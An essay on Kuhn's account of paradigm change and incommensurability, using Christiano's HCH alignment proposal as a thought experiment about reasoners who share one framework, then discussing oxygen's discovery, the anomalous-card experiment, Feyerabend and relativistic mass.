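# Paradigm Change, Incommensurability and the Limits of Reasoning from Within One Framework

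## What is HCH, and what do its copies share?

Scientists work within frameworks of concepts, assumptions, methods and standards that they mostly take for granted. Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, argued in the 1960s that a science sometimes replaces its whole framework, and that the old and new frameworks are then "incommensurable", meaning they lack a common measure. Someone who starts with only one framework may never think of the alternative and, if shown it, may judge it by the standards of the framework it would replace.

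In an ordinary scientific community, it is hard to tell how serious this problem is, because the members differ in age, training and temperament, and because time and money run out. A cleaner test case would have many reasoners with exactly the same starting point and almost no limit on their labour. Research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want) offers such a case, called HCH, or "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, one person answers a question with the help of copies of himself, who can call on further copies.

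### Hugh and his machine

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in January 2016), Paul Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. Given a question, the machine returns exactly what Hugh would answer if he could use the machine. The imitated Hugh can therefore ask the machine his own questions, and another imitated Hugh, who has the same help, answers them, and so on.

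In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his ideas, Alex Zhu (2018) pictures HCH as an infinite tree of people in boxes. Each person can break up his question, pass the parts to people in other boxes, and get the answers back at once. If the answers took time to arrive, the person at the top would run out of time before the tree had done anything useful.

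Christiano wanted a target for AI systems. In an earlier post, *Implementing our considered judgment*, he reasoned that if a program gave the right answer to any question, one could ask it "What should the machine do?" and build a machine that did that. But "right" is hard to define. It could mean "whatever Hugh would conclude after thinking for ten thousand years", but nobody knows what state Hugh would be in by then. HCH can be stated exactly because it needs only ordinary stretches of thought by an actual person and a rule for combining them. Christiano called it the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", but he added that it had "plenty of problems", and he did not claim that this judgment would be correct.

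Nobody can build the infinite tree, but Christiano also defined versions that a machine could run. In one, an algorithm predicts what a human would say after consulting the algorithm's own predictions. Such a system can be no more capable than the algorithm. The infinite tree is more useful for questions about frameworks because it removes nearly every limit except Hugh's own.

### A question goes down the tree and comes back

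Multiplying 351 by 5019 is a simple example. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied how to split reasoning into small tasks, uses this problem and gives 300 × 5019 as one of the subquestions. The rest could go like this. The Hugh at the top also asks for 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019. The copy who receives 300 × 5019 sees only that question. He asks a copy of his own for 3 × 5019, gets back 15,057, puts two zeros on the end and returns 1,505,700. The other two copies return 250,950 and 5,019. The Hugh at the top adds the three numbers and reports 1,761,669.

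A mathematical conjecture is harder. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's post, described how HCH might handle one. Hugh cannot prove the conjecture but thinks he could with three lemmas (smaller results to build on), A, B and C, so he asks for each separately. The copy who gets A is stuck too and asks for Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy who gets Aa sees how to prove it and writes the proof down. The copy working on A then reads the answers on all three, which may include proofs, disproofs and "I didn't get anywhere", and either settles A or sends out new questions. Because the branches cannot see each other, the tree may prove the same useful lemma thousands of times.

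In both examples, Hugh has to know how to break a question into parts. He learned how to do this for multiplication at school. For the conjecture, he has to come up with the lemmas himself, and every copy below him who meets a similar problem has the same methods of breaking it up to try.

Another commenter, Richard_Kennaway, worried that the recursion might never end, which is a defect in the definition as it stands. Write R[Q, J] for the answer that Hugh gives to Q when he can consult a question-answerer J. The post on considered judgment requires a J that agrees with Hugh's own answers, so that J(Q) = R[Q, J] for every Q. A theorem of Brouwer's guarantees that at least one such J exists if answers may be random, but not that there is only one. If Hugh just forwards every question unchanged, the condition becomes J(Q) = J(Q), which any answers satisfy. Christiano agreed in the comments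 that unless the chains of questions end, HCH has a whole class of solutions, and that ruling out a bad one would take work. The usual remedy is for Hugh to ask only questions that are in some sense smaller than the one he received.

Kennaway's other worry is more relevant to frameworks. He suggested that even if the recursion ends, it only produces the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, but faster.

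Christiano later proposed a stronger version of the model, "strong HCH," in which a copy can send follow-up messages to another copy it has already consulted. Copies can also pass each other pointers, which are short references to a stored text or to another copy. Zhu's description adds a shared external memory, where one copy can leave results for others to use.

### The size of a small tree

How much labour is this? A commenter called cousin_it proposed a bounded version: ten levels, ten queries per person, and one day for each person to think. The top level has one Hugh, the next has ten, the next a hundred, and the tenth has 10⁹. The total is

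1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 person-days,

or about 3 million person-years. One billion of those days, nine tenths of the total, fall on the bottom level, where a copy has nobody left to ask. The figure is very sensitive to the number of queries. With two per person instead of ten, the same ten levels come to 1,023 person-days, a little under three years.

No single copy in the large tree thinks for longer than a day. As cousin_it remarked, a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus, so if Hugh does not know calculus when he starts, none of the billion copies will ever know it in the way that a second-year student does. Zhu takes up a version of this problem, in which the tree has to work out how to build a rocket although its human never learned calculus. He thinks that this would be difficult for plain HCH and possible for strong HCH, where the knowledge would build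 up in the shared memory while the people acted as workers, rather like ants in a colony. He also says that he is still somewhat confused about the details. That seems the right amount of confidence, given that nobody has spelled out what the ants would do. (Christiano's own guess about what the ten-level tree could discover was a good deal bolder.)

### What the copies have in common

Suppose Hugh is a physicist who finished his training in 1900. Every copy starts the day with his education, so all of them know Newton's mechanics and almost certainly none knows the geometry of curved spaces, which mathematicians had by then but few physicists studied. The copies share his vocabulary, in which "mass" and "simultaneous" have the senses he learned. They share his exemplars, the solved problems (such as the pendulum and the planet in its orbit) from which he learned to see new problems as like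 old ones. They also share his values, including his sense of what makes an answer good and how much accuracy he would give up for simplicity. They have the same blind spots too, so if Hugh has never thought to doubt that two events simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for everybody, no copy begins with that doubt.

Adding more copies of Hugh helps correct ordinary mistakes, but not blind spots that all the copies share. Zhu mentions combining agents who are each right, say, 80% of the time into a group that is right nearly always. If eleven such agents take a majority vote and their errors are independent, the group is right about 98.8% of the time. Slips in addition are close to independent, because another copy on another try will probably not make the same one. But a mistake that comes from Hugh's training appears in all eleven copies, so the vote can't correct it.

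Copies of Hugh can differ only because they receive different questions, read different messages, or think differently by chance. In the post on considered judgment, Christiano holds himself and his surroundings fixed, with "the same two days unfolding over and over again" and a new question and question-answerer each time. Messages can make a large difference, since a copy who spends his day on a long, careful note from below has in effect had a day of schooling that the others missed, though that schooling is still the work of other copies of Hugh. By chance, ten copies given the same question on the same morning can write ten different answers. But these are draws from a single distribution, and an idea that would never occur to Hugh under any question or message has probability zero in all of them.

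Christiano saw a form of this problem early. He noted that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, however many copies of the child took part. He replied that adults may have crossed a threshold, because an adult knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and can make use of the answer within a few days. But he gave this only a "good chance" of being true, and conceded that if there is no such threshold, the child's failure strongly suggests that the adult will fail too. The physicist of 1900 is past any such threshold, but it is less clear whether knowing to ask about one's approach helps when all the approaches one can think of come from the same training.

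### Producing a framework and recognising one

This raises the questions of whether such a group could produce a new framework and whether it would recognise one as better than its own. The recurring example is general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory, which replaced Newton's force of gravity with the curvature of space and time. It serves as the example because a Hugh trained in 1900 would never have heard of it.

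Whether the copies can produce an answer and whether they would prefer it are separate questions, because producing one is sometimes only a matter of labour. Christiano pointed out that HCH can search by brute force, so it can find the best answer if it can reliably tell which of two answers is better. He limited an answer to a file of at most one gigabyte, which makes the number of possible answers finite. Hugh can ask one copy for the best file that begins with a 0 and another for the best file that begins with a 1, then compare the two. Each copy splits his own half in the same way. Those files include a complete textbook of general relativity. The unbounded tree will reach the textbook, but will return it only if the copies who compare it with its rivals prefer it. Christiano also warned that such a search may return something very persuasive but inaccurate.

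The ten-level tree can do none of this. If each of its 1.1 billion copies examined one candidate, together they could get through every string of 30 bits, which is less than four characters of text. A new framework would have to come from a copy's own thinking. Suppose the decisive idea has one chance in a billion of occurring to Hugh on a given day and, generously, that every copy is working on a question where it could occur. The chance that at least one copy has the idea is then about two in three. That copy is most likely on the bottom level, though, so each of the nine copies in line above him would have to see that an odd answer to a small question deserves passing on.

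There is some reason to expect recognition to be the easier half. In *The Paradox of Self-Consultation and A Theory of Epistemic Work*, Baumgaertner and Molyneux (2025) ask how anyone can learn something new by questioning himself, which nearly describes HCH. In their example, a philosopher publishes a definition of knowledge, and months later somebody produces a counterexample. She immediately sees that it is genuine, although she had failed to think of it herself. Theories are very hard to devise, counterexamples are moderately hard to find, and checking a counterexample is trivial. On their account, this is because each harder task involves repeating the easier one many times. Finding a theory requires repeated searches for counterexamples, and each search involves many checks. The philosopher had the information all along, but getting at it took work. If that is right, a tree with three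 million years of work available should be good at this sort of inquiry, and Kennaway's "but faster" understates what it can do.

However, their philosopher already has the concept of knowledge. She can tell that the counterexample is genuine because it concerns a word she has used competently all her life. The authors' case that checking is easy rests on familiar episodes in philosophy like this one, not on measurements. Hugh in 1900 has no such competence with curved space-time. He would have to judge a theory in which gravity is no longer a force by using a feel for good physical explanations that he acquired from Newton's examples.

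## How does one paradigm replace another?

Physicists came to accept general relativity, although most of them had learned their subject from Newton's examples. Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) gives a general account of how a scientific community makes such a change. A field settles on a paradigm, and its members spend years solving puzzles within it, which Kuhn called normal science. Some results are anomalies, and occasionally one causes so much trouble that members lose confidence in the paradigm, which Kuhn called a crisis. Somebody then proposes a rival. If it wins over the community, that is a revolution, and a new period of normal science begins. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn answered his critics and made this scheme somewhat less tidy.

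### Settling on a paradigm

In one of Kuhn's examples, no single view of light had general support before the end of the seventeenth century. Some writers took light to be particles given off by objects, others thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and others thought the eye sent something out. Each writer had to start from the foundations and spent much of his work arguing with the other schools. Newton's *Opticks*, which treats light as particles, gave the field its first paradigm. Physicists then had specific problems to work on, such as looking for the pressure that light particles should exert on a solid body. The early wave theorists of the nineteenth century had no reason to look for this pressure.

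Kuhn thought a piece of work could play this part if it was impressive enough to draw people away from rival schools and unfinished enough to leave them plenty to do. Normal science is the work of completing it. Kuhn compared this to solving puzzles, because the solver takes for granted that there is a solution and that finding it depends on his own skill. If he fails, his colleagues blame him rather than the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that one reproducible anomaly should be enough to reject a theory. On Kuhn's account, scientists doing normal science are not testing their main theory.

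### What physicists learn from the pendulum

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely. Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, counted at least twenty-two uses of it in the book, and in the postscript he reduced them to two. The broad sense, which he renamed the "disciplinary matrix", covers everything the members of a specialist community share that explains why they understand each other so easily and agree so often. It includes equations that nobody disputes, models such as the picture of gas molecules as tiny billiard balls, values such as a preference for accurate predictions, and exemplars, which are model problems and their solutions. The exemplars are the narrow sense of "paradigm", which Kuhn thought was the deeper one and the part of his book that readers had understood least.

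Students often report that they have read a chapter of a textbook, understood all of it, and then cannot do the problems at the end. Kuhn took this seriously. According to Newton's f = ma, force equals mass times acceleration, but a student cannot tell from the equation what to count as the force or the acceleration in a given case. For a falling stone, the force is the stone's whole weight, and the equation becomes

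mg = m d²s/dt²,

where s is the distance fallen. For a pendulum of length l at an angle θ from the vertical, only part of the weight acts along the arc, and the student has to express the acceleration through the changing angle:

mg sin θ = −ml d²θ/dt².

Kuhn called f = ma a "law-sketch" because its form changes with the problem. Two weights joined by springs need a pair of equations, and the equation for a gyroscope hardly looks like f = ma. Students learn to use the law-sketch by working through examples until they can see a new problem as like one they have already solved.

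Working scientists also solve new problems by seeing them as like problems already solved. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he came to see the ball as like a pendulum. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's pendulums fastened together. Daniel Bernoulli worked out the speed of water flowing out of a tank by treating the water as like Huygens's pendulum. The principle "Actual descent equals potential ascent" covers all of these cases, but Kuhn argued that somebody who knew its words and none of the problems could not apply it.

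Kuhn called this ability "tacit knowledge", a term he borrowed from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. He argued that a list of rules cannot replace it, because writing the rules would require an answer to the question "Similar with respect to what?", and people see the similarity before they have an answer. A man recognises his mother in the street without checking criteria. He may look for criteria afterwards, if the woman turns out to have red hair and his mother does not. Those criteria depend on cases he can already sort, so they do not replace the examples that taught him to sort them.

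This is better evidence about how people learn physics than about what a patient enough author could write down. However, Kuhn did not think the ability was private or mysterious. Members of a group share it and can correct it, and he was experimenting with a computer program to study it.

### Why only precise expectations can fail

Normal science does not aim at novelty, yet it is good at producing it. Kuhn explained why in a chapter called *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*: "Anomaly appears only against the background provided by the paradigm." For sixty years after Newton first calculated it, the predicted motion of the moon's perigee (the point of its orbit closest to the earth) was only half of what astronomers observed. A vaguer theory would have given no figure to compare with the observations.

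The discovery of X-rays illustrates the same point. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was studying cathode rays, which an electric discharge produces in a nearly empty glass tube, when a chemically coated screen some distance from his shielded apparatus began to glow. At least one other investigator had seen such a glow and made nothing of it. Röntgen knew his screen should not be glowing, and he spent seven weeks finding out why it was.

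Kuhn also thought scientists' reluctance to give up a paradigm was useful. Because they do not drop it at the first difficulty, long and detailed work has failed to resolve the anomalies that eventually lead them to abandon it.

### What turns a puzzle into a crisis

Most anomalies never cause a crisis. When the moon's observed motion disagreed with Newton's theory, a few people proposed changing his law of gravity, but hardly anyone took them seriously, and in 1750 the French mathematician Clairaut showed that only the mathematics of the calculation had been wrong. Mercury's motion also disagreed with the theory, and astronomers set the problem aside for later. General relativity eventually explained the discrepancy, but according to Kuhn, Mercury had played no part in the crisis that preceded it.

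The size of a discrepancy, then, does not decide whether scientists treat it as a puzzle or as evidence against their paradigm. Kuhn held that any unsolved puzzle can be seen as such evidence from another viewpoint. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz saw puzzles in fitting Newton's theory together with Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, while Einstein saw counterexamples. Kuhn doubted that any general rule determines when scientists make this shift, but he listed circumstances that can lead to it, several of which usually combine. An anomaly may contradict something fundamental, as the failure to detect the earth's motion through the ether (the medium that was supposed to carry light) did for physicists who accepted Maxwell's theory. It may interfere with something practical, as errors in Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy did with the design of the calendar. Or the best people in the field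 may have tried for too long to resolve it without success.

In a crisis, partial solutions multiply until scientists no longer agree about what their paradigm is. They argue over fundamentals, turn to philosophy, and try experiments just to see what will happen. A few months before Heisenberg opened the way to a new quantum theory, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli wrote to a friend that he wished he had been a movie comedian and had never heard of physics. Sometimes the old methods solve the problem after all, and sometimes everyone agrees to leave it to a later generation with better tools. Otherwise, a rival paradigm appears.

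Kuhn claimed that scientists never abandon a paradigm until they have another to replace it. A paradigm gives them problems to work on and ways to work on them, so "to reject one paradigm without simultaneously substituting another is to reject science itself." They always reject the old paradigm and accept the new one in a single decision, which involves comparing both with nature and with each other. Kuhn offered this as a generalisation from history, but he also wrote that scientists could not do otherwise "and still remain scientists", which makes it partly true by definition. A chemist who gave up every theory of burning and went on weighing things would not be a counterexample, because Kuhn would not count him as a scientist.

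A related claim has better historical support, that a rival theory fails to win acceptance if it appears before the established one has serious problems. Aristarchus proposed a sun-centred astronomy in the third century BC, when earth-centred astronomy had no problems that his proposal might have solved. Kuhn compared new theories to new machine tools, which a manufacturer does not buy while the old ones still work.

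Kuhn said little about how anyone thinks of a rival paradigm. He wrote that it may come "all at once, sometimes in the middle of the night", to someone deeply immersed in the crisis, and he suspected that this step might always remain inscrutable. He claimed that the inventors of new paradigms have almost always been either very young or very new to the field, which he attributed to their having little past practice to tie them to the old rules. In a footnote he admitted that the point about youth was close to a cliché, that his support for it was impressionistic, and that it "badly needs systematic investigation". A list of great innovators could not settle the question without a count of the young people and newcomers who worked in the same fields and changed nothing.

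Once a paradigm has a rival, each side argues from its own paradigm. Kuhn compared this to a political revolution, in which the parties recognise no institution that could judge between them, and concluded that persuasion must play a large part in settling the dispute. Two further questions are how far reasons that both sides accept can settle it, and whether the two theories share enough vocabulary to contradict each other (the problem of incommensurability).

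### Priestley, Lavoisier and the new gas

Kuhn's most detailed case is oxygen. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. This fits wood, whose ash is lighter than the wood. But many metals gain weight when heated. Some Islamic chemists had known this long before, and several seventeenth-century investigators concluded that the metal takes something from the air. Most chemists saw no need for that conclusion, because they did not always treat weight as a measure of how much matter a body contains.

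During the eighteenth century, chemists used the balance more, learned to collect gases, and gradually absorbed Newton's theory of gravitation, so they came to treat extra weight as extra matter. NYU's *Kuhn* lecture notes add that in a closed vessel, the metal gains as much weight as the air around it loses. Supporters of phlogiston could still answer that it had negative weight, or that particles of fire entered the metal as the phlogiston left. By the early 1770s there were almost as many versions of the phlogiston theory as chemists working on gases, which Kuhn regarded as a usual symptom of crisis.

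Late in 1772 Antoine Lavoisier deposited a sealed note with the French Academy of Sciences. In it he wrote that he was convinced burning bodies absorb some part of the air, though he did not yet know which part. Two years later Joseph Priestley, an English clergyman and chemist who was collecting the "airs" that various solids gave off, heated red oxide of mercury and collected the gas it released. Carl Scheele, a Swedish apothecary, had already made the same gas but published too late to influence what followed. Over the next three years Priestley and Lavoisier each changed their minds about what the gas was.

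| Year | Chemist | What he took the gas to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1774 | Priestley | Nitrous oxide, which he already knew |
| 1775 | Priestley | Common air with less phlogiston than usual |
| 1775 | Lavoisier | Air itself, only purer |
| 1777 | Lavoisier | A distinct gas, one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere |

A standard laboratory test helped mislead them. To measure the "goodness" of air, chemists mixed it with a fixed amount of nitric oxide over water and measured how much gas remained. They knew how much ordinary air left and expected any other gas to leave more. The new gas left about as much as ordinary air, so both men took it for a kind of air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide, and almost no gas remained. The usual amount had been too small to show that the new gas could use up far more nitric oxide than air does.

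Kuhn concluded that any exact date between 1774 and 1777 for the discovery of oxygen is arbitrary, because discovering a new sort of thing means recognising both that it exists and what it is, and this takes time. Having some impure oxygen in a vessel is not enough, since anyone who ever bottled air had that. Priestley never recognised what the gas was, and went on thinking of it as air without phlogiston. Lavoisier has a better claim, but in 1777 he believed that oxygen gas was a "principle of acidity" combined with caloric, the supposed matter of heat. Chemists kept the principle of acidity until after 1810 and caloric until the 1860s, and by then oxygen had long been a standard substance.

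That conclusion is modest, since it leaves a window of only three years, and one can fairly credit Priestley with isolating the gas and Lavoisier with saying, roughly, what it was. Kuhn's explanation of the difference between the two men matters more. Lavoisier saw a new gas in experiments where Priestley saw altered air, and Kuhn attributed this largely to the sealed note, which showed that Lavoisier was already looking for whatever burning bodies absorb.

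But the note also doesn't fit the scheme well. Lavoisier deposited it less than a year after the first thorough study of the weight problem, and before Priestley's publications had shown how serious the phlogiston theory's problems were. Kuhn noticed this, and allowed that in such cases a minor breakdown had been enough to give one person a new way of looking at the field.

### Red spades and black hearts

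Kuhn used a psychology experiment as a small-scale model of how people come to notice an anomaly. Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five playing cards each. Between one and four of the five had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, three times for 30, and so on up to a full second, until the student had named it correctly twice in a row.

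On average the students recognised normal cards at 28 milliseconds and altered ones at 114. By 350 milliseconds they had recognised every normal card, but at a full second they still got about 10% of the altered ones wrong. Before recognising what was wrong, all but one student reported altered cards as normal, often with confidence, for example calling the black four of hearts a four of spades. Half at some point saw a red spade or club as being a colour in between, such as purple or brown, or as a black card in red light. Sixteen had spells of real confusion, which normal cards never caused, and one was no longer sure what a spade looked like.

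Practice with normal cards did not help. Practice with altered cards did: a student who met an altered card first of all needed 360 milliseconds, while one who had already seen two or three of them needed 84. (These figures and the 114 cannot all be plain averages of the same data. At most half of the altered cards in any series came after two others, and the rest took 230 milliseconds or more, so a plain average would be above 150. The direction of the effect is safer than its size.)

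The experiment does support Kuhn on some points. People with a firm expectation can confidently report what is not in front of them, and in six cases a student stuck to a wrong answer for more than 50 exposures, nearly the whole series. Other students vaguely sensed that something was wrong before they found the correct answer, which somewhat resembles Lavoisier's dissatisfaction with phlogiston.

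However, the students already knew what red and spades were and only had to combine the two concepts, whereas Lavoisier had to arrive at a kind of substance that had no place in existing chemistry. Kuhn offered the experiment "either as a metaphor or because it reflects the nature of the mind", and it is safer to read it as a metaphor.

Even Bruner and Postman's interpretation, that people resist perceiving what they do not expect, is in some doubt. The entry *On the Perception of Incongruity* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one replication, by Horner and Tung in 2011, and gives its outcome as mixed. It quotes the finding that the results are "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". Altered cards might be harder to recognise for some other reason.

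### How often do sciences change like this?

In *Kuhn*, Sharrock and Read defend Kuhn against most of his critics, but they estimate that the argument of his book takes up barely ten thousand words without the historical illustrations. Much therefore depends on whether the history supports him. The philosopher Dudley Shapere complained in a 1964 review that "paradigm" covered so much that it was hard to tell a new paradigm from a new version of the old one. Stephen Toulmin, also a philosopher, argued that sciences change through a long series of smaller changes, so that normal and revolutionary science differ only in degree. Other critics doubted that a crisis always precedes a paradigm change. Some pointed out that scientists had disagreed about the nature of matter until quite recently, without a shared paradigm.

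Kuhn conceded in the postscript that a crisis usually precedes a revolution but need not, and that its cause may lie outside the field, for instance in an instrument that another specialty has developed. On theories of matter, he replied that the critics should have looked at a community rather than a subject. Until about 1920 no single scientific community specialized in the theory of matter. Chemists in the early nineteenth century could agree on the weights in which elements combine while disagreeing about whether atoms existed.

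He also thought his famous examples had misled readers into supposing that all revolutions are on the scale of Copernicus's or Einstein's. A revolution is a change in what a group is committed to, and the group may have fewer than twenty-five members. The discovery of X-rays, for example, upset physicists who worked with cathode rays, because these physicists now had to shield their equipment and repeat old experiments. Lord Kelvin at first called the rays a hoax. Astronomers, however, could just add X-rays to the list of known radiations.

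This answers the charge that revolutions are rare, but it partly concedes the charge that they are less than total. If small groups go through revolutions regularly, most of science stays in place during any one of them, and it becomes hard to reject Toulmin's view that normal and revolutionary science differ only in degree. Kuhn's view remains distinctive in holding that even a small revolution takes something away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what philosophers now call "Kuhn-loss", in which scientists after a revolution may have no explanation for something their predecessors thought they had explained. So a science does not develop only by addition, even if the losses are usually small.

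Later historians have also warned against finding revolutions wherever a field changes quickly. In *The Mythical Revolutions of American Psychology*, Leahey examined the usual story that behaviourism overthrew the study of the mind and cognitive psychology then overthrew behaviourism. Based on how psychologists saw these changes at the time, he concluded that both were rapid but continuous. Psychology is not the hardest test for Kuhn, though, because he left open which parts of social science had acquired a paradigm at all.

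## What does it mean to call theories incommensurable?

Kuhn took the word "incommensurable" from geometry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, the idea goes back to Euclid. The usual example is a square, whose side and diagonal have no common unit. Suppose that they had one. Choose the largest unit that fits both exactly, so that the side is m units long and the diagonal n units, where m and n are whole numbers. By Pythagoras's theorem,

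n² = 2m².

So n² is even, which makes n even, say n = 2k. Then 4k² = 2m², so m² = 2k², and m is even as well. But then a unit twice as long would also fit both lengths, so the chosen unit was not the largest. Therefore no unit, however small, measures both lines exactly.

The side and diagonal of a square can still be compared. If the side is 70 units, the diagonal is just under 99, because 2 × 70² is 9,800 and 99² is 9,801. Smaller units can make the error as small as we like. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, quotes a 1976 passage in which Kuhn complained that most readers had missed this. They thought he meant that theories could not be compared, whereas the two lines lack "not comparability but a unit of length" that measures both exactly.

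The misreading persists in the encyclopedia article *Incommensurability* (Shapere, 1998), which attributes to Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend the view that Newton's and Einstein's concepts of mass are "too radically different to be compared at all". Both men repeatedly denied this. Looking back on his choice of word in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn explained that a common language plays the part of the common unit. Two theories are incommensurable if both cannot be fully translated into any one language.

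### Problems, meanings and perception

Kuhn came to the idea of incommensurability by reading Aristotle. As a graduate student in physics in the 1940s, he kept finding passages in Aristotle's physics that looked like nonsense, and he could not believe that so able a man had written them. They confused him partly because he read "motion", the standard translation of the Greek *kinesis*, as change of place, while Aristotle used the word for many kinds of change, including growth. Once Kuhn read this word and a few others in Aristotle's senses, the passages made sense. He gave up theoretical physics to study this experience.

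In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn used "incommensurable" to cover three differences between paradigms that he thought occurred together, a much wider meaning than a difference in vocabulary.

Scientists in different paradigms disagree about which problems a theory has to solve and what counts as solving them. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his mechanics because it did not explain why bodies attract each other, and followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any mechanics to explain this. Once physicists accepted Newton's theory, they stopped regarding the cause of attraction as a proper question, until general relativity answered it.

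Incommensurable theories also use the same words with different meanings. On Kuhn's account, the move to Einstein's physics meant changing the meanings of "space", "time", "matter" and "force" together, because each word gets its meaning partly from the others.

Scientists working in different paradigms also see different things. When an Aristotelian looked at what a Newtonian calls a pendulum, he saw a string holding back the natural fall of a heavy body. In an early nineteenth-century dispute, the chemist Berthollet saw compounds whose ingredients could combine in varying proportions where his opponent Proust saw only mixtures. Kuhn even wrote that such scientists work "in different worlds", although he admitted that he could not explain in what sense this was true.

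That last claim drew the most criticism, since it can sound as if the air itself changed when Lavoisier changed his theory. Kuhn also wrote that the world does not change with the paradigm, and Sankey finds that the book never quite settles which he meant. A weaker reading, which Sankey thinks fits Kuhn's later work, is that the "world" of a theory is the set of things its words refer to, so Lavoisier's world included oxygen and Priestley's included phlogiston. On that reading, the claim is mostly about meaning and reference, and one can discuss it without deciding how much training affects perception.

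People can disagree about which problems a theory should solve and what standards it should meet, even when they mean the same things by their terms. Philosophers now call this methodological incommensurability, but Kuhn came to use "incommensurable" only for differences of meaning, which is how Feyerabend had first used it.

### Feyerabend on universal theories

Feyerabend, an Austrian philosopher of science, published the term "incommensurable" in 1962, the same year as Kuhn. He was criticizing the view, held by many philosophers at the time, that science progresses when a better theory absorbs an older one by logical deduction. Ernest Nagel thought the laws of the older science should follow from the assumptions of the newer one. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim thought any explanation should logically imply what it explains. Both accounts require words to keep their meanings from one theory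 to the next, because a deduction is invalid if a word changes meaning partway through.

Feyerabend, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, accepted this for statements like "All ravens are black", which people test by looking at ravens. He denied it for universal theories, such as Newton's theory of gravitation, which apply to everything physical and can be tested only through more particular laws derived from them. He thought that a physicist who adopts such a theory also adopts a view about what sorts of things exist, and that this view determines the meaning of even the words used to report observations.

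The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Feyerabend's example of the sentence "The ball fell down." Someone trained in late medieval physics would mean that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, while a Newtonian would mean that gravity pulled it towards the earth's centre of mass. On his view, they make two different statements, even though they watch the same ball and say the same sentence. So if one theory implied "The ball fell down" and the other "The ball did not fall down", the two predictions would not contradict each other.

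This sounds absurd, since the two observers could bet on the ball and would agree about who had won. Feyerabend's answer was that an observation sentence is one that people produce in certain circumstances, whatever its content. So the observers can settle the bet by agreeing on when to say "The ball fell down", even if they disagree about what it means.

Feyerabend also described how an experiment could decide between theories that do not logically contradict each other. Small particles in a liquid jiggle constantly, which is called Brownian motion. People had long known this, and it did not count against classical thermodynamics, which treated heat without reference to atoms. Einstein then used the theory that heat is the motion of molecules to predict the jiggling quantitatively, and the physicist Jean Perrin confirmed the prediction. Brownian motion counted against the older theory only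 after that. Feyerabend held that the molecular theory won because it had predicted something its rival could not explain, and that nobody needed a neutral description of the particles.

### What relativity keeps of Newton's "mass"

Both men used "mass" as an example. In Newton's mechanics, a body of mass m moving at speed v has momentum

p = mv.

In Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905), the momentum is

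p = mv / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. At the speed at which the earth goes round the sun, about 30 kilometres a second, the two formulas differ by five parts in a billion. At half the speed of light, relativity gives a momentum 15% larger, and at nine tenths of it, more than twice as large. So at low speeds, Newton's numbers come back. Philosophers who thought as Nagel did took this to show that Newton's mechanics is a special case of Einstein's.

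The formula for energy shows why Kuhn disagreed. In relativity, a moving body has energy

E = mc² / √(1 − v²/c²) = mc² + ½mv² + ⅜mv⁴/c² + …

The term ½mv² is the Newtonian kinetic energy, and at low speeds the terms after it are negligible. But mc², the energy a body has even at rest, has no counterpart in Newton's mechanics. It means that mass can change into other forms of energy. In Newtonian mechanics, the total mass of a thing's parts never changes, but in relativity this is only approximately true. When a slow neutron joins a proton, the nucleus they form has about 0.12% less mass than the two had separately, and gamma radiation carries away nearly all of the difference as energy.

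Kuhn concluded that when a physicist derives the low-speed formula p = mv from relativity, the result is not Newton's law, although it looks identical. In the derived formula, m stands for a mass that can become energy. At low speeds, physicists can measure this mass and Newton's in the same way, but "even then they must not be conceived to be the same."

Feyerabend was right that this is not a strict deduction of Newton's theory. But his further conclusion, that relativity cannot explain why Newton's predictions succeeded, holds only if explaining means deducing the same statements. A physicist can calculate from relativity that using Newton's formula for a body moving as fast as the earth gives an error of a few parts in a billion. That seems a good explanation of why nobody noticed the error for two centuries. Feyerabend also allowed that the concepts of relativity are rich enough to state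 all the facts that Newtonian physics had captured. The example is therefore better evidence against the deductive account of progress than against the claim that new theories can explain the successes of old ones.

### How students learn "force", "mass" and "weight"

Over the next three decades, Kuhn made his claim narrower and more precise. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), he compared his original use of "incommensurability" with Feyerabend's and described Feyerabend's claims as broader. In the same paper he introduced "local incommensurability", the idea that most words shared by two successive theories keep their meanings, and translation fails only for a small group of terms whose definitions depend on each other. Kuhn maintained that this had been his view of language all along. Sankey replies that it was "far from obvious" in 1962, and philosophers still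 disagree about whether Kuhn had clarified his position or changed it.

In his later papers, Kuhn tried to explain why the difficult words come in groups. He called a community's structured vocabulary its "lexicon", and *Dubbing and Redubbing* describes how physics students acquire part of it. They already have words for bodies, places, times and accelerations. They learn "force" from examples such as a stretched spring or a muscular effort, and also from certain motions, which is harder. Children, like Aristotelians, think that a thrown stone moves because of a force and that a spinning top or a falling stone moves by itself. For a Newtonian, all three involve forces. Kuhn recalled that a lecture demonstration of a block of ice sliding across a sheet of glass had helped him get rid of the older intuition.

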